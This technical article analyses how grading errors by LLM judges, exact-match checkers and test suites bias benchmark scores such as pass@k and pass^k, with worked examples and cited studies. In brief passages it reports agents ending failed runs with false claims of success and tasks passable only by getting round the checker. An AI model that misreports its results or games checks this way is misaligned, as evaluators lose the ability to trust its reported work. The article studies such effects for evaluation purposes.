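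The faults can lower or raise scores. Some tests require details that the instructions leave out, so they reject working code. If a test calls a function by a name the model couldn't have known, nearly every correct attempt will fail. Other tests barely check the requested feature, so incomplete solutions pass. The engineers chose weak tests as the main fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% in the agent review. OpenAI also found underspecified and misleading instructions. Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best models now pass 80.3% of all tasks, so if 30% are broken, they must be passing at least a third of the broken ones.

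Wrong grades can repeat when a grader handles a topic or question badly. *SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) compared 16 small LLM graders, all of which saw the reference answer. With one-word verdicts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 95.9% of the time on maths but only 58.7% on general reasoning. The gap was closer to 10 points for the Phi-4 and Qwen 3 families.

The same LLM grader can score answers too low on one topic and too high on another. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) compared three LLM graders with a human instructor on 3,041 student answers in computer science, scored out of 10. DeepSeek's scores were 1.16 points too low on software architecture and 0.32 too high on Spring Boot, a framework for web applications.

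Wrong grades can repeat within a single question as well as across a topic. Zhou and colleagues found that LLM graders without a reference answer tend to solve the problem themselves and compare the attempt with their own solution. If that solution is wrong, the grader may reject every correct attempt. In 39.1% of the false rejections on hard problems, the grader had made such a mistake. However, the questions that cause errors vary by grader. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that the errors of three leading LLM graders overlapped by only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks.

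### Which way LLM graders tend to err

LLM graders more often accept wrong answers than reject right ones, but there are enough exceptions that an evaluator should check the particular grader.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models grade 600 answers to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, with the reference answer provided. The grades were 96.5% accurate on average. False acceptances made up 81.3% of the errors with a short prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. More reasoning effort made almost no difference. The choice of model mattered most. At least 96.6% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors were false acceptances under every prompt. On 124 questions where the graders nearly all agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all false rejections.

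That study's results call for caution for two reasons. First, Vaugrante and Hagendorff treated a grade as correct if at least 90% of the 60 combinations of model, prompt and reasoning effort agreed on it. A mistake shared by nearly all the graders would have counted as a correct grade, so the study would therefore miss the most widely repeated errors. Second, 81.3% is the share of grading errors that were false acceptances, not the share of wrong answers that graders accepted. On a very hard benchmark many answers are wrong, so graders have more opportunities for false acceptances than for false rejections.

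*OSReward* (2026) tested LLM graders on records of agents operating a computer. False acceptances outnumbered false rejections three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest graders. The graders relied much more on the agent's own account than on the screenshots, so they often passed failed runs that ended with a claim of success. An agent that habitually ends this way could receive the same false acceptance on repeated attempts. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five LLM graders were more lenient than human experts, and GPT-5.4 was slightly stricter.

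*Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a clear exception on questions about legislation. Its LLM grader rejected 15% of the answers that people judged correct and accepted only 3% of those they judged incorrect. The grader was often too strict with answers that were factually consistent but incomplete. Zhao and colleagues found one strict grader, one lenient one and one with almost no average bias.

Rule-based checkers that match answers mostly err by rejecting correct ones. Gupta and Joshi report that one such checker had a false rejection rate of 10.4% and no false acceptances on MATH-500, while an LLM grader had a false rejection rate of 16.2% and a false acceptance rate of 33.6%. Test suites more often err by accepting wrong answers, because they don't check everything. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a grader's errors depends more on what it checks and who built it than on whether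 it is a program or a language model.

### The study of 24,998 groups of eight answers

*Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) is the largest direct attempt to measure whether grading errors cluster within questions. GRPO is a training method that samples a group of answers to each question and rewards those that score above the group's average.

Xin sampled eight attempts per question from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open-weight model, on maths questions from GSM8K, MATH and DeepMath-103K. This gave 24,998 complete groups, or 199,984 attempts. The four main graders were all rule-based. One required an exact match with the reference answer, one ignored differences in spacing and typesetting commands, one compared numbers with a small tolerance, and the most flexible also handled fractions, percentages and unordered lists.

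The pooled intraclass correlation was 0.530, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.500 to 0.560. At that correlation, eight grades carry about as much information as 1.7 independent ones. The estimate was 0.523 after 2,000 groups, so adding more groups barely changed it.

Xin also sorted the groups by the form of the answer and began a second run with the larger Qwen2.5-7B:

| Form of the answer | Groups (1.5B) | Correlation (1.5B) | Correlation (7B, partial) |
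|---|---|---|---|
| Degree or percent sign | 109 | −0.001 | n/a |
| Unit written as text | 2,444 | −0.001 | 0.000 |
| Trailing space | 1,723 | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Small number | 8,648 | 0.381 | 0.524 |
| Fraction | 3,826 | 0.469 | 0.608 |
| Other symbolic expression | 7,550 | 0.586 | 0.715 |
| Large number | 243 | 0.660 | 0.429 |
| Interval or tuple | 147 | 0.664 | 0.697 |
| Square root | 270 | 0.685 | 0.594 |

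Errors appear to cluster most when the checker has to interpret mathematical structure, and hardly at all when it only has to ignore a unit or a space. But a correlation near zero doesn't rule out repeated errors. A checker that rejected almost every answer with a unit would also show a correlation near zero, because its error rate would be much the same in every group.

The 7B run had a pooled correlation of 0.657, which makes eight grades equivalent to 1.43 independent ones. It covered only about 6,500 groups, from 13 of 50 planned batches, and has no confidence interval. The larger model also ran in a compressed form, while the smaller one did not. Some of the larger model's rows rest on few groups, and such small samples can be unreliable. In the main run, the value for large numbers rose from 0 at 29 groups to 0.660 at 243. These results are therefore only tentative evidence that the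 correlation is higher for the stronger model.

The study's formula uses an indicator for "an error on completion i", but Xin never defines an error. Human annotators labeled 5,556 of the attempts, but Xin computed the correlation using only the checkers' verdicts and the reference answers. If rejections counted as errors, a question that the small model always gets wrong would contribute eight "errors" even though the checker was right every time.

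A model's ordinary tendency to get some questions always right and others always wrong could account for the study's entire figure of 0.530. The checkers accepted only about 26% of attempts, and in roughly 65% of groups all eight grades were the same. If acceptance rates vary between questions according to a beta distribution (a standard model for rates), those two figures imply a correlation of about 0.6 among the grades themselves, which is already above 0.530. The study's figure is therefore good evidence that *grades* cluster, but weak evidence about how much grading *errors* do.

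**Choosing the checker by answer form.** The human labels support one premise of the argument, that errors depend on the answer's format. Among labelled answers with a unit, the exact-match checker was right 60.3% of the time and the numerical checker 100%. Among labelled answers ending in a full stop, the numerical checker was right only 75.0% of the time, and CompassVerifier-3B, a small LLM grader, did best at 86.7%.

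Xin used these results to build a router, which sends each answer to the grader with the best record on that form. It was 97.1% accurate, but covered only 55.6% of the labelled answers. Exact matching was 75.9% accurate and the looser matching 89.5%, but both were tested on all the answers, so these figures aren't directly comparable with the router's. Xin also chose the graders and tested the router on the same labels, which tends to overstate its accuracy. The two annotators agreed on all 200 answers they both labelled, which Xin warns is unusual for a task with borderline cases. Routing by form looks promising, but it needs testing on new answers.

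### Could question difficulty explain the clustering?

Some questions are harder to grade than others, and that alone produces a positive correlation between errors when an evaluator pools all the questions. So even with correctly labelled errors, a positive correlation wouldn't show that similar answers cause the clusters. Xin raises this objection, and Gupta and Joshi repeat it.

Suppose a grader accepts wrong answers to question t with probability fₜ and decides each attempt separately, as if by tossing a biased coin. Across questions, the correlation between two of its errors is

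ρ = Var(fₜ) / [f̄(1 − f̄)],

where f̄ is the average of fₜ. Let fₜ be 0.80 on a fifth of the questions and 0.05 on the rest. The average is 0.20, the variance is 0.09, and ρ is 0.09/0.16, or about 0.56. That is slightly more than Xin's figure, although the errors within each question are completely independent.

Differences in how hard the questions are for the tested model can have a similar effect. Suppose the grader accepts 20% of wrong answers on every question and never rejects a right one, and the model always gets half the questions right and the other half wrong. All the grading errors then fall on the questions the model gets wrong, and the correlation between errors on attempts at the same question is 0.11 over the whole benchmark. The correlation would be zero if measured only among wrong answers, as Zhang and Martinez do.

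The objection is correct, but it conflicts with the original argument less than it seems to. If a model samples each attempt afresh and the grader marks each one alone, errors are always independent given the question. Iyengar assumes this explicitly, so all the dependence between attempts comes from rates that differ between questions. Similar answers are one reason the rates differ. If a model's wrong attempts all give the same answer and the grader is repeatable, fₜ will be close to 0 or 1, depending on whether the grader accepts that answer. If the wrong attempts give many different answers, fₜ averages over them and will usually be less extreme.

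It remains open whether the grader misjudges particular answers or handles the whole question badly, and Xin leaves separating these causes to future work. An evaluator could test this by comparing pairs of wrong attempts at the same question. If the whole question is the problem, two attempts with different wrong answers should share a grading error as often as two with the same wrong answer, so r and s in the earlier formula would be equal. If particular answers are the problem, r should be well above s. The cause affects the choice of remedy, since a faulty reference needs repair however varied the attempts are.

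The loss of information is the same either way, because the design effect depends on the size of the correlation, not its cause. In the example with ρ = 0.56, eight grades of wrong attempts at one question give about as much information as 1.6 independent ones. Extra attempts help determine whether that question's false acceptance rate is 0.80 or 0.05, but estimating the overall rate of 0.20 takes more questions.

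## How repeated errors change average accuracy, pass@k and pass^k

Clustering of grading errors leaves the expected average accuracy unchanged but makes the measured average less precise. It also shifts the expected values of pass@k and pass^k, and on some benchmarks the shift is towards the true values.

Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions. The tested model always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50, and an evaluator collects k = 10 attempts at each. With perfect grading, average accuracy, pass@10 and pass^10 would all be 50%. The actual grader has a false acceptance rate f and a false rejection rate g of 5% each. Real models solve many questions only some of the time, but the example leaves such questions out at first so that any question with mixed grades must contain a grading error.

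If a model solves a question with probability p, the grader accepts an attempt at it with probability

q = p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f.

In the example, q is 0.95 for the questions the model solves and 0.05 for the rest. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) gives the same formula for a grader that makes only false acceptances. The counting formulas for pass@k and pass^k use accepted attempts, so for each question they estimate 1 − (1 − q)ᵏ and qᵏ instead of the true values. Collecting more than ten attempts per question would make these estimates more precise but would not remove the distortion. Milletarì and Kundu accordingly define a task's success probability for a fixed pair of agent and grader.

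### Average accuracy: same mean, wider error

If the true average accuracy is A, the expected observed value is

A(1 − g) + (1 − A)f.

In the example, this is 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475 + 0.025 = 50%. The grader should wrongly reject about 25 of the 500 correct attempts and wrongly accept about 25 of the 500 wrong ones, so the errors cancel. In general, the bias is (1 − A)f − Ag.

The correlation ρ doesn't appear in this formula, because the expected value of a sum is the same whether or not its terms are correlated. Zhang and Martinez ran simulations in which 30% of answers were correct, the false acceptance rate was 15% and the false rejection rate was 10%. The formula predicts a bias of 7.5 percentage points. With one grade per answer, the simulated bias was between 7.2 and 8.2 points at every correlation from 0 to 0.9.

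A single pair of error rates is a simplification. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) reports that LLM graders accepted 12.4% of an agent's failed attempts at tasks no other agent had solved, but 23–26% at tasks at least one other agent had solved. One GPT-4o grader accepted between 4.7% and 17.9% of failures, depending on which agent produced them. The f in the formula is therefore the average over the tested model's own wrong attempts, and a rate measured on another model may not apply.

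Clustering does change the precision. One grade in the example has an error variance of 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If all 1,000 grades have independent errors, the variance of their mean is 0.0475/1,000, which gives a standard deviation of 0.69 percentage points. Clustering multiplies the variance by the design effect, 1 + 9ρ:

| Correlation | Design effect | Standard deviation of average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
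| 0 | 1 | 0.69 points |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 1.62 points |
| 1 | 10 | 2.18 points |

At a correlation of 0.5, increasing the attempts per question from ten to a thousand would reduce the standard deviation only from 1.62 to 1.54 points, while increasing the number of questions from 100 to 400 would halve it.

These figures cover only grading errors and show how the score would vary if the evaluator drew new questions of the same kind. Rerunning the same benchmark may not reveal any of this variation, because a wrong reference answer stays wrong on every rerun.

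### Pass@10 and pass^10 with independent errors

If errors are independent, each of the ten grades is a separate chance for one. For a question the model never solves:

- the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 1 − 0.5987 = 0.4013
- the chance of ten acceptances is 0.05¹⁰, which is practically zero.

For a question the model always solves:

- the chance of at least one acceptance is 1 − 0.05¹⁰, which is practically one
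- the chance of ten acceptances is 0.95¹⁰ = 0.5987.

Half the questions are of each kind, so the expected scores are

pass@10 = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4013 = 0.701

pass^10 = 0.5 × 0.5987 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.299.

Pass@10 and pass^10 should both be 0.5. An error rate of 5% per grade moves each score by 20 points, because one wrong grade among a question's ten is enough to change its result. The roughly 25 false acceptances fall on about 20 questions, each of which then counts as solved for pass@10.

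### When errors always repeat

At a correlation of 1, the grader treats all ten attempts at a question alike. It accepts all ten with probability 0.05 if the model never solves the question, and rejects all ten with probability 0.05 if the model always solves it. The chance of at least one acceptance is then the same as the chance of ten, so

pass@10 = pass^10 = 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.5.

The average number of grading errors is still about 50 in 1,000, but the errors now fall on about five questions. On average, 2.5 of these questions should have failed but pass every time, and 2.5 should have passed but fail every time.

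The 50% is also correct only on average. Wrongly passed and wrongly failed questions cancel exactly in about 19% of runs. In the other runs, the score is too high or too low. Its standard deviation is 2.18 points, the same as for average accuracy.

### Between the two: the beta-binomial model

Real correlations usually lie somewhere between 0 and 1. The *beta-binomial model* handles them by giving each question its own error rate, drawn from a beta distribution, and then treating the grades within the question as independent. For false acceptances, the distribution has the parameters

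α = f(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − f)(1 − ρ)/ρ,

which give it an average of f and a correlation of ρ. Zhang and Martinez use this model for repeated grades of one answer, but the mathematics is the same for grades of several attempts at one question.

For ρ = 0.5, the factor (1 − ρ)/ρ is 1, so α = 0.05 and β = 0.95. This distribution puts most questions' error rates close to 0 and a few close to 1. Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, apply the beta distribution to a tested model's success rates and derive simple products for pass@k and pass^k. The same products work for grading errors. The chance that the grader accepts none of k wrong attempts is the product of

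(β + i) / (α + β + i)

for i from 0 to k − 1. Each factor is the chance that the grader rejects the next wrong attempt, given that it has rejected all the earlier ones. That chance starts at 0.95 and rises, because every correct rejection is evidence that this question isn't one of those that fool the grader. For ten attempts the product is

0.95 × 0.975 × 0.983 × 0.988 × 0.990 × 0.992 × 0.993 × 0.994 × 0.994 × 0.995 = 0.8621.

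The chance that it accepts all ten uses α + i in the numerator. Here the first false acceptance is unlikely, but each one makes the next more likely:

0.05 × 0.525 × 0.683 × 0.763 × 0.810 × 0.842 × 0.864 × 0.881 × 0.894 × 0.905 = 0.0057.

Since both error rates are 5%, the same two numbers apply to false rejections on the questions the model always solves. The grader rejects none of those ten attempts with probability 0.8621 and all of them with probability 0.0057. Therefore

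pass@10 = 0.5 × (1 − 0.0057) + 0.5 × (1 − 0.8621) = 0.4971 + 0.0690 = 0.566

pass^10 = 0.5 × 0.8621 + 0.5 × 0.0057 = 0.4310 + 0.0029 = 0.434.

The differences come from how the false acceptances are spread. The expected results for the 50 questions that the model never solves are:

| Correlation | No attempt accepted | Some accepted | All ten accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9 | 20.1 | 0.0 |
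| 0.5 | 43.1 | 6.6 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 47.5 | 0.0 | 2.5 |

Every row contains the same expected number of false acceptances, 25.

The beta distribution is a convenient choice, but other distributions with the same error rates and correlation can give different values of pass@k. If the grader instead erred 52.5% of the time on 9.5% of questions and never on the rest, the average error rate would still be 5% and the correlation still 0.5, but pass@10 would be 54.8%. If it always erred on 2.6% of questions and erred 2.5% of the time on the rest, the average and correlation would again be the same, but pass@10 would be 60.9%. So a measured correlation is enough to calculate the standard deviation of average accuracy exactly, but only to estimate pass@k roughly.

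### False acceptances as attempts increase

The distortion depends strongly on k. In the same example, the expected values of pass@k and pass^k, in per cent, are:

| k | Independent errors | Correlation 0.5 | Errors always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 and 50.0 | 50.0 and 50.0 | 50.0 and 50.0 |
| 3 | 57.1 and 42.9 | 53.6 and 46.4 | 50.0 and 50.0 |
| 10 | 70.1 and 29.9 | 56.6 and 43.4 | 50.0 and 50.0 |
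| 100 | 99.7 and 0.3 | 61.5 and 38.5 | 50.0 and 50.0 |

If grading errors are independent, the benchmark looks almost completely solved after a hundred attempts, even though the model can't solve half of it. Among the questions the model never solves, the share with no false acceptance halves every 13.5 attempts. At a correlation of 0.5, that share falls roughly as k^(−0.05), so halving it takes about a million times as many attempts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) and Tironi and colleagues both derive this kind of slow decline for models' own success rates. It occurs whenever many questions have a rate, whether of success or false acceptance, very close to zero.

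Even a tiny rate of independent false acceptances can inflate pass@k when k is large. In *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) computed pass@256 for image generators, using automatic image evaluators as graders. They measured false acceptances by pairing images with prompts meant for other images. One evaluator accepted 1 of 3,200 mismatched pairs, a rate of 0.03%. At that rate, a prompt the generator can never satisfy would have a 7.7% chance of passing at k = 256. At the upper end of the uncertainty range for the rate, the chance would be 31.6%. The test used unrelated images, so it provides little evidence about images that nearly fit the prompt, where false acceptances are probably more common.

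Wang and colleagues also recomputed their comparisons with a version of pass@k that requires at least two accepted attempts, because a single false acceptance can't satisfy it. This rule helps less as errors become more correlated. For a never-solved question in the 100-question example, it lowers the chance of passing from 40.1% to 8.6% if errors are independent, but only from 13.8% to 9.5% at a correlation of 0.5. If errors always repeat, the chance stays at 5%, because a grader that accepts a wrong answer once will accept it again.

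The same applies to using the number of accepted attempts as a sign of confidence. *Mining or Synthesis?* considers questions for which the model needs N attempts to get one answer accepted, and shows that such answers become less trustworthy as N increases. If the grader accepts one attempt in N and never makes false rejections, its formulas imply that the chance of a false acceptance is

(N − 1)f / (1 − f).

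With f = 5%, this is 5% for N = 2, 47% for N = 10 and 100% for N = 20. An evaluator could therefore find most of the independent errors by inspecting the questions with only one or two accepted attempts.

This inspection misses repeated false acceptances because they produce full marks. In the always-repeating case, an average of 50 questions have ten acceptances out of ten, including 2.5 that the model can't solve. Those questions look like the model's most reliable successes, so an evaluator has little reason to read the answers. On coding tasks, a test suite that barely checks the requested feature produces repeated false acceptances.

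### False rejections and questions that look unsolvable

Independent false rejections barely lower pass@k. A model that always solves a question passes if the grader accepts any one of its ten correct attempts, and a grader with an independent 5% chance of rejecting each attempt will almost never reject all ten. But these errors do lower pass^k, which fell from 50% to 30% in the example. Repeated false rejections lower both scores, and additional attempts don't help because the grader rejects each correct attempt for the same reason.

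A question with no accepted attempts out of a hundred is thus either too hard for the model or one on which the grader rejects nearly every correct attempt. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* says that, with frontier models, a pass@100 of 0% is "most often a signal of a broken task, not an incapable agent". This advice applies best to strong models. Suppose a model can solve 95 of 100 questions, and the grader wrongly rejects 5% of solvable questions and wrongly accepts 5% of unsolvable ones, repeating the same error on every attempt. On average, the grader would wrongly fail 4.75 solvable questions and correctly fail 4.75 unsolvable ones, so half of the apparent failures would be grading errors. For the model that solves 50 questions, the share would be only 5%.

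An audit of coding and command-line tasks found a lower share of faults. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 tasks on which no agent had passed honestly. Programs check the results of these tasks. The outcomes were:

- 78 tasks had a reference solution that passed and no other detected fault.
- 14 had a reference solution that failed.
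- 8 failed mainly because of infrastructure problems.
- 4 could be passed only by getting round the checker.
- 21 lacked enough evidence to show that any solution would pass.

At least 26 of the 125 zeros had a cause other than difficulty, while 78 (62%) looked genuine. The proportion is specific to this collection, whose contributors were trying to write tasks that current agents can't do. The 78 may include undetected false rejections, because a passing reference solution shows only that the checker accepts one correct approach, and it may reject others that agents use. For 53 of the 78, the researchers had only one run of the reference solution.

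Task faults can have a large effect on pass^k. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, studied the airline part of τ-bench, where a program checks each attempt. They used LLM graders to look for attempts that the benchmark had misgraded, then checked every task by hand. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had policy inconsistencies, eight had ambiguous instructions and eight had database or grading errors. Excluding those 25 tasks raised the average pass^5 of 13 agents from 20.8% to 40.0%.

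These numbers imply that the agents passed all five attempts on only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks. (An average of 20.8% over 50 tasks is 10.4 tasks, and 40.0% of the 25 sound ones is 10, which leaves 0.4 of the 25 faulty ones.) Repeated false rejections would produce this result. The correction may be too large, though. The researchers developed their criteria by looking at tasks on which almost every agent failed, so the excluded tasks may also have been harder than average. And when instructions are ambiguous, it isn't always clear that the agent's result was correct.

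### When opposite errors do not cancel

The always-repeating case gave the right total because there were as many false acceptances as false rejections. This requires (1 − A)f = Ag. If the two error rates are equal, this holds only when the model solves exactly half the questions.

If the model solves every question either always or never, and grading errors always repeat, all three scores have the same expected value, f + (1 − f − g)A. With 5% error rates, a model that solves 20 of the 100 questions would score 23% on average, and one that solves 80 would score 77%. The real difference of 60 points shrinks to 54, a factor of 1 − f − g = 0.9. Grading errors shrink expected differences in average accuracy by this factor however correlated they are, provided the grader has the same error rates for both models.

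Errors can also go mostly or entirely in one direction. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a rule-based checker that required an exact match. It rejected 48 of 115 correct answers and accepted none of 26 wrong ones. Applied to the 100-question example, those rates would give:

| Score | True value | Independent errors | Errors always repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
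| Average accuracy | 50% | 29.1% | 29.1% |
| Pass@10 | 50% | 50.0% | 29.1% |
| Pass^10 | 50% | 0.2% | 29.1% |

A checker that rejects 42% of correct answers would give an almost perfect pass@10 if its errors were independent across attempts. An exact-match checker has no randomness, so whether its errors are independent depends on how much the tested model varies its wording between attempts.

Looser matching, which accepted any response containing the reference answer, cut false rejections from 48 to 19 but accepted 2 of the 26 wrong answers. At these error rates, the expected score would be 45.6% if every error repeated. This is much closer to 50%, partly because there are fewer errors and partly because false acceptances now offset some of the false rejections. About 12 of the 100 questions would still have the wrong result, and neither comparing total scores nor correcting only the total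 would identify them.

### The gap between pass@k and pass^k

When an evaluator collects exactly k attempts per question, the difference between pass@k and pass^k is the share of questions with mixed grades (at least one acceptance and one rejection). Ye and colleagues interpret a large gap as limited consistency in the tested agent. *LOGIGEN* (2026) calls this gap a "capability-consistency gap", and *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analytical tasks, reports it alongside both scores for each agent.

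The 100-question example shows how grading errors can make this interpretation wrong. The tested model is perfectly consistent, so the true gap is zero. The observed gap at k = 10 is 40 points with independent errors, 13 points at a correlation of 0.5, and zero if the errors always repeat. An evaluator with an inconsistent grader would conclude that the model is unreliable.

Repeated errors can have the opposite effect on questions that the model solves only sometimes. If it solves a question on half its attempts, the true pass@10 is 99.9% and the true pass^10 is 0.1%. Independent false acceptances and false rejections at 5% each leave both scores unchanged, because q is still 0.5. If errors instead always repeat, and the two types affect questions independently of each other, the grader accepts every answer on 4.75% of such questions and rejects every answer on another 4.75%. Pass@10 then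 falls to 95.2%, while pass^10 rises to 4.8%, nearly fifty times its true value, which makes the model look more consistent than it is.

It can be hard to tell how much of a drop in pass^k comes from the grader. In LOGIGEN's tests on τ²-Bench, the successor to τ-bench, one model's pass^k on retail tasks fell from 81.6% at k = 1 to 56.1% at k = 4. Those two values alone would also fit a model that always solves 92% of the tasks and never solves the rest, marked by a grader with an independent false rejection rate of 12%. That rate seems implausibly high for the benchmark's grader, a program that compares database records, so most of the drop probably reflects the model. With a noisy LLM grader, it would be harder to rule out grading errors as the main cause.

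Two models marked by the same grader can also have different gaps for reasons unrelated to their reliability. Even if both always solve the same questions, the one that varies its wording more will tend to have the larger gap, because its grading errors are closer to independent.

A gap of zero can also mean that an agent fails consistently. On one group of 18 tasks in DMAIC-Bench, GLM-5.3-Flash scored zero on both pass@3 and pass^3, so there was no gap. The scores alone can't show whether the agent failed every attempt or the grader repeatedly rejected correct work, because both produce zeros throughout.

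### The score of the majority answer

Some evaluators report how often the tested model's most common answer is right. They group the k attempts at a question by final answer and grade only the most common one. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) points out that this score needs more information than pass@k. Suppose four of ten attempts are correct. If the six wrong attempts all give different answers, the correct answer is the most common. If all six give the same wrong answer, that answer is the most common. In both cases, average accuracy is 40% and the question counts as solved under pass@10.

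Because the grader marks only one answer per question, there is no group of grades within a question for errors to cluster in. If the majority answer is truly correct on a share M of questions, the expected observed score is

M(1 − g) + (1 − M)f.

This doesn't depend on the correlation or directly on k. In the 100-question example, the majority answer is right on 50 questions, so the expected score is again 50%, whereas pass@10 could be anywhere from 50% to 70%. The disadvantage is lower precision, because there are 100 grades instead of 1,000. The standard deviation from grading errors is always 2.18 points, the same as for average accuracy when errors always repeat.

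The error rates f and g may also differ from those for ordinary attempts, because they now apply to the answers that win the vote. If the wrong answers that a model repeats are also the more plausible ones, the false acceptance rate will probably be higher for majority answers than for randomly chosen wrong attempts. An evaluator correcting a majority-answer score should therefore measure the error rates on majority answers.

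Researchers often compare this score with pass@k to see how much a better way of choosing among the attempts could improve accuracy. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) tested three models on 150 questions with 16 responses each. The majority answer was correct 78.4% of the time, and at least one response was correct 87.7% of the time, so choosing a correct response whenever there was one would raise accuracy by 9.3 percentage points.

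Grading errors can greatly exaggerate the potential gain from better selection. If a grader with independent 5% error rates had marked those responses, the majority-answer score would fall to about 75.6%. Each of the 12.3% of questions with no correct response would have a 56% chance of at least one false acceptance in 16 attempts, adding nearly 7 points to pass@16. The apparent gain from better selection would roughly double, to about 19 points, and most of the increase would come from these questions, even though they have no correct response to select. If false acceptances always repeated across attempts at the same question, these questions would add only about 0.6 points to pass@16.

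## A model judge and code execution compared over 128 attempts

The 100-question example used assumed error rates. Fetanat provides measured grades from a study in which an LLM grader and a rule-based checker that runs the code marked the same 128 attempts at each of 421 coding questions. The questions came from two benchmarks of short Python functions, 164 from HumanEval and 257 from MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems).

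The tested models were the original Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and two versions of it with further training. The test-trained model's rewards came from running tests, and the grader-trained model's rewards came from an LLM grader.

An earlier evaluation had saved 32 attempts per question from each model, and fewer than 0.5% of those answers were invalid, meaning they had no code or code that Python couldn't parse. Fetanat then generated 128 new attempts per question from the released model files. The original model's invalid share was still 0.40%, but the test-trained model's rose to 63.04% and the grader-trained model's to 66.90%. Nearly all the grader-trained model's invalid answers had an unmatched closing bracket, as in `for i in range(1, len(numbers))):`.

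The cause of the damage is unknown. The model files may have been corrupted or loaded wrongly, but no one had kept checksums of the files or full records of the settings. Both trained models came through the same release process, so the damage should be counted as one incident, and it isn't evidence that training against an LLM grader breaks code. The comparison doesn't depend on the cause, because both graders judged the same answers. The damage helps the comparison because Python can't run a program it can't parse, so every approval of an invalid answer is a false acceptance, however good the tests are.

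The LLM grader was Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct at temperature 0. It took the question, a reference solution and the answer being graded as input, and output 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect. The checker ran the code against the benchmark's tests and passed it only if the run produced an explicit success signal.

### Scores at 1, 32 and 128 attempts

All scores are in per cent, and the gaps are in percentage points:

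| Grader | Tested model | Pass@1 | Pass@32 | Pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM grader | Original | 84.12 | 96.10 | 97.15 |
| LLM grader | Test-trained | 67.45 | 92.70 | 95.25 |
| LLM grader | Grader-trained | 68.10 | 93.95 | 96.44 |
| LLM grader | *Gap, original minus grader-trained* | 16.01 | 2.15 | 0.71 |
| Execution | Original | 33.74 | 42.88 | 44.18 |
| Execution | Test-trained | 12.39 | 26.32 | 30.17 |
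| Execution | Grader-trained | 11.42 | 24.73 | 28.27 |
| Execution | *Gap, original minus grader-trained* | 22.32 | 18.15 | 15.91 |

The LLM grader scores the grader-trained model 16.0 points below the original with one attempt, but only 0.7 points below with 128 attempts (95% confidence interval −1.2 to 2.6). Over 128 attempts, the grader approved at least one answer on 409 questions for the original model and 406 for the grader-trained model, even though most of the grader-trained model's answers can't run. Grading by code execution instead gives counts of 186 and 119.

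Some narrowing of the gap between the two models is legitimate, since retries give a weaker model more chances to catch up, and the gap measured by execution also shrinks. The LLM grader's average accuracy (pass@1) showed the damage much better here than its pass@128, but still understated it. By execution, the grader-trained model succeeded about a third as often as the original, whereas the LLM grader's pass@1 put the ratio at about four-fifths.

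### Why one lenient approval was enough

The LLM grader approved 83.4% of the grader-trained model's valid answers and 60.6% of its invalid ones. Invalid answers were so common that they made up 59.5% of the grader's approvals. Overall, it approved 68.1% of this model's attempts. If it approved attempts independently and at the same rate on every question, five attempts would give a 99.7% chance of at least one approval. Both models' scores were therefore close to their ceiling long before 128 attempts, which left little room for a difference between them.

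The grader counted 406 questions as solved by the grader-trained model, but for 126 of them, it had approved only programs that can't run. Excluding those questions leaves 280.

A stricter grader helped less than one might expect. Fetanat also had the 7B version of Qwen-2.5 mark the damaged models' answers. It approved 30.4% of the grader-trained model's invalid answers, half the larger grader's rate, yet pass@128 was still 84.8%. Oddly, the larger grader was more lenient, but both belong to the same model family, so this is limited evidence about the effect of size in general.

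### Adding one surplus bracket

The damaged models may differ from the original in more than their brackets, so Fetanat ran a controlled experiment on the original model's answers. It used 32 attempts per question, inserted one surplus bracket into a random share of them, and had the 72B grader mark all of them again:

| Answers with an added bracket | Answers that parse | Pass@32, LLM grader | Pass@32, execution |
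|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.5% | 96.2% | 42.8% |
| 59.6% | 39.9% | 96.0% | 41.1% |
| 99.5% (the rest were already invalid) | 0% | 91.9% | 0% |

Breaking 60% of the answers changed the LLM grader's pass@32 by a single question, and the execution score barely changed either. Because the brackets were scattered at random, about 13 of a question's 32 answers stayed intact, and pass@32 needs only one success. Even a perfect grader would have shown little change. The last row is more informative about the grader because the LLM grader's score was still 91.9% when no answer could run.

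Each altered answer differs from its original by one character. The grader approved 84.1% of the originals and 60.2% of the altered copies. These totals imply that it still approved between 53% and 72% of the answers it had approved before the bracket broke them, so the bracket changed its verdict on fewer than half of those answers.

Only about a third of the original model's answers passed the tests. The other pairs may contain two programs that are wrong in different ways, in which case the grader would be right to reject both. Fetanat doesn't give separate approval rates for the pairs that began with a working program. Those rates would best show how the grader treats near-duplicates when one is correct and the other isn't.

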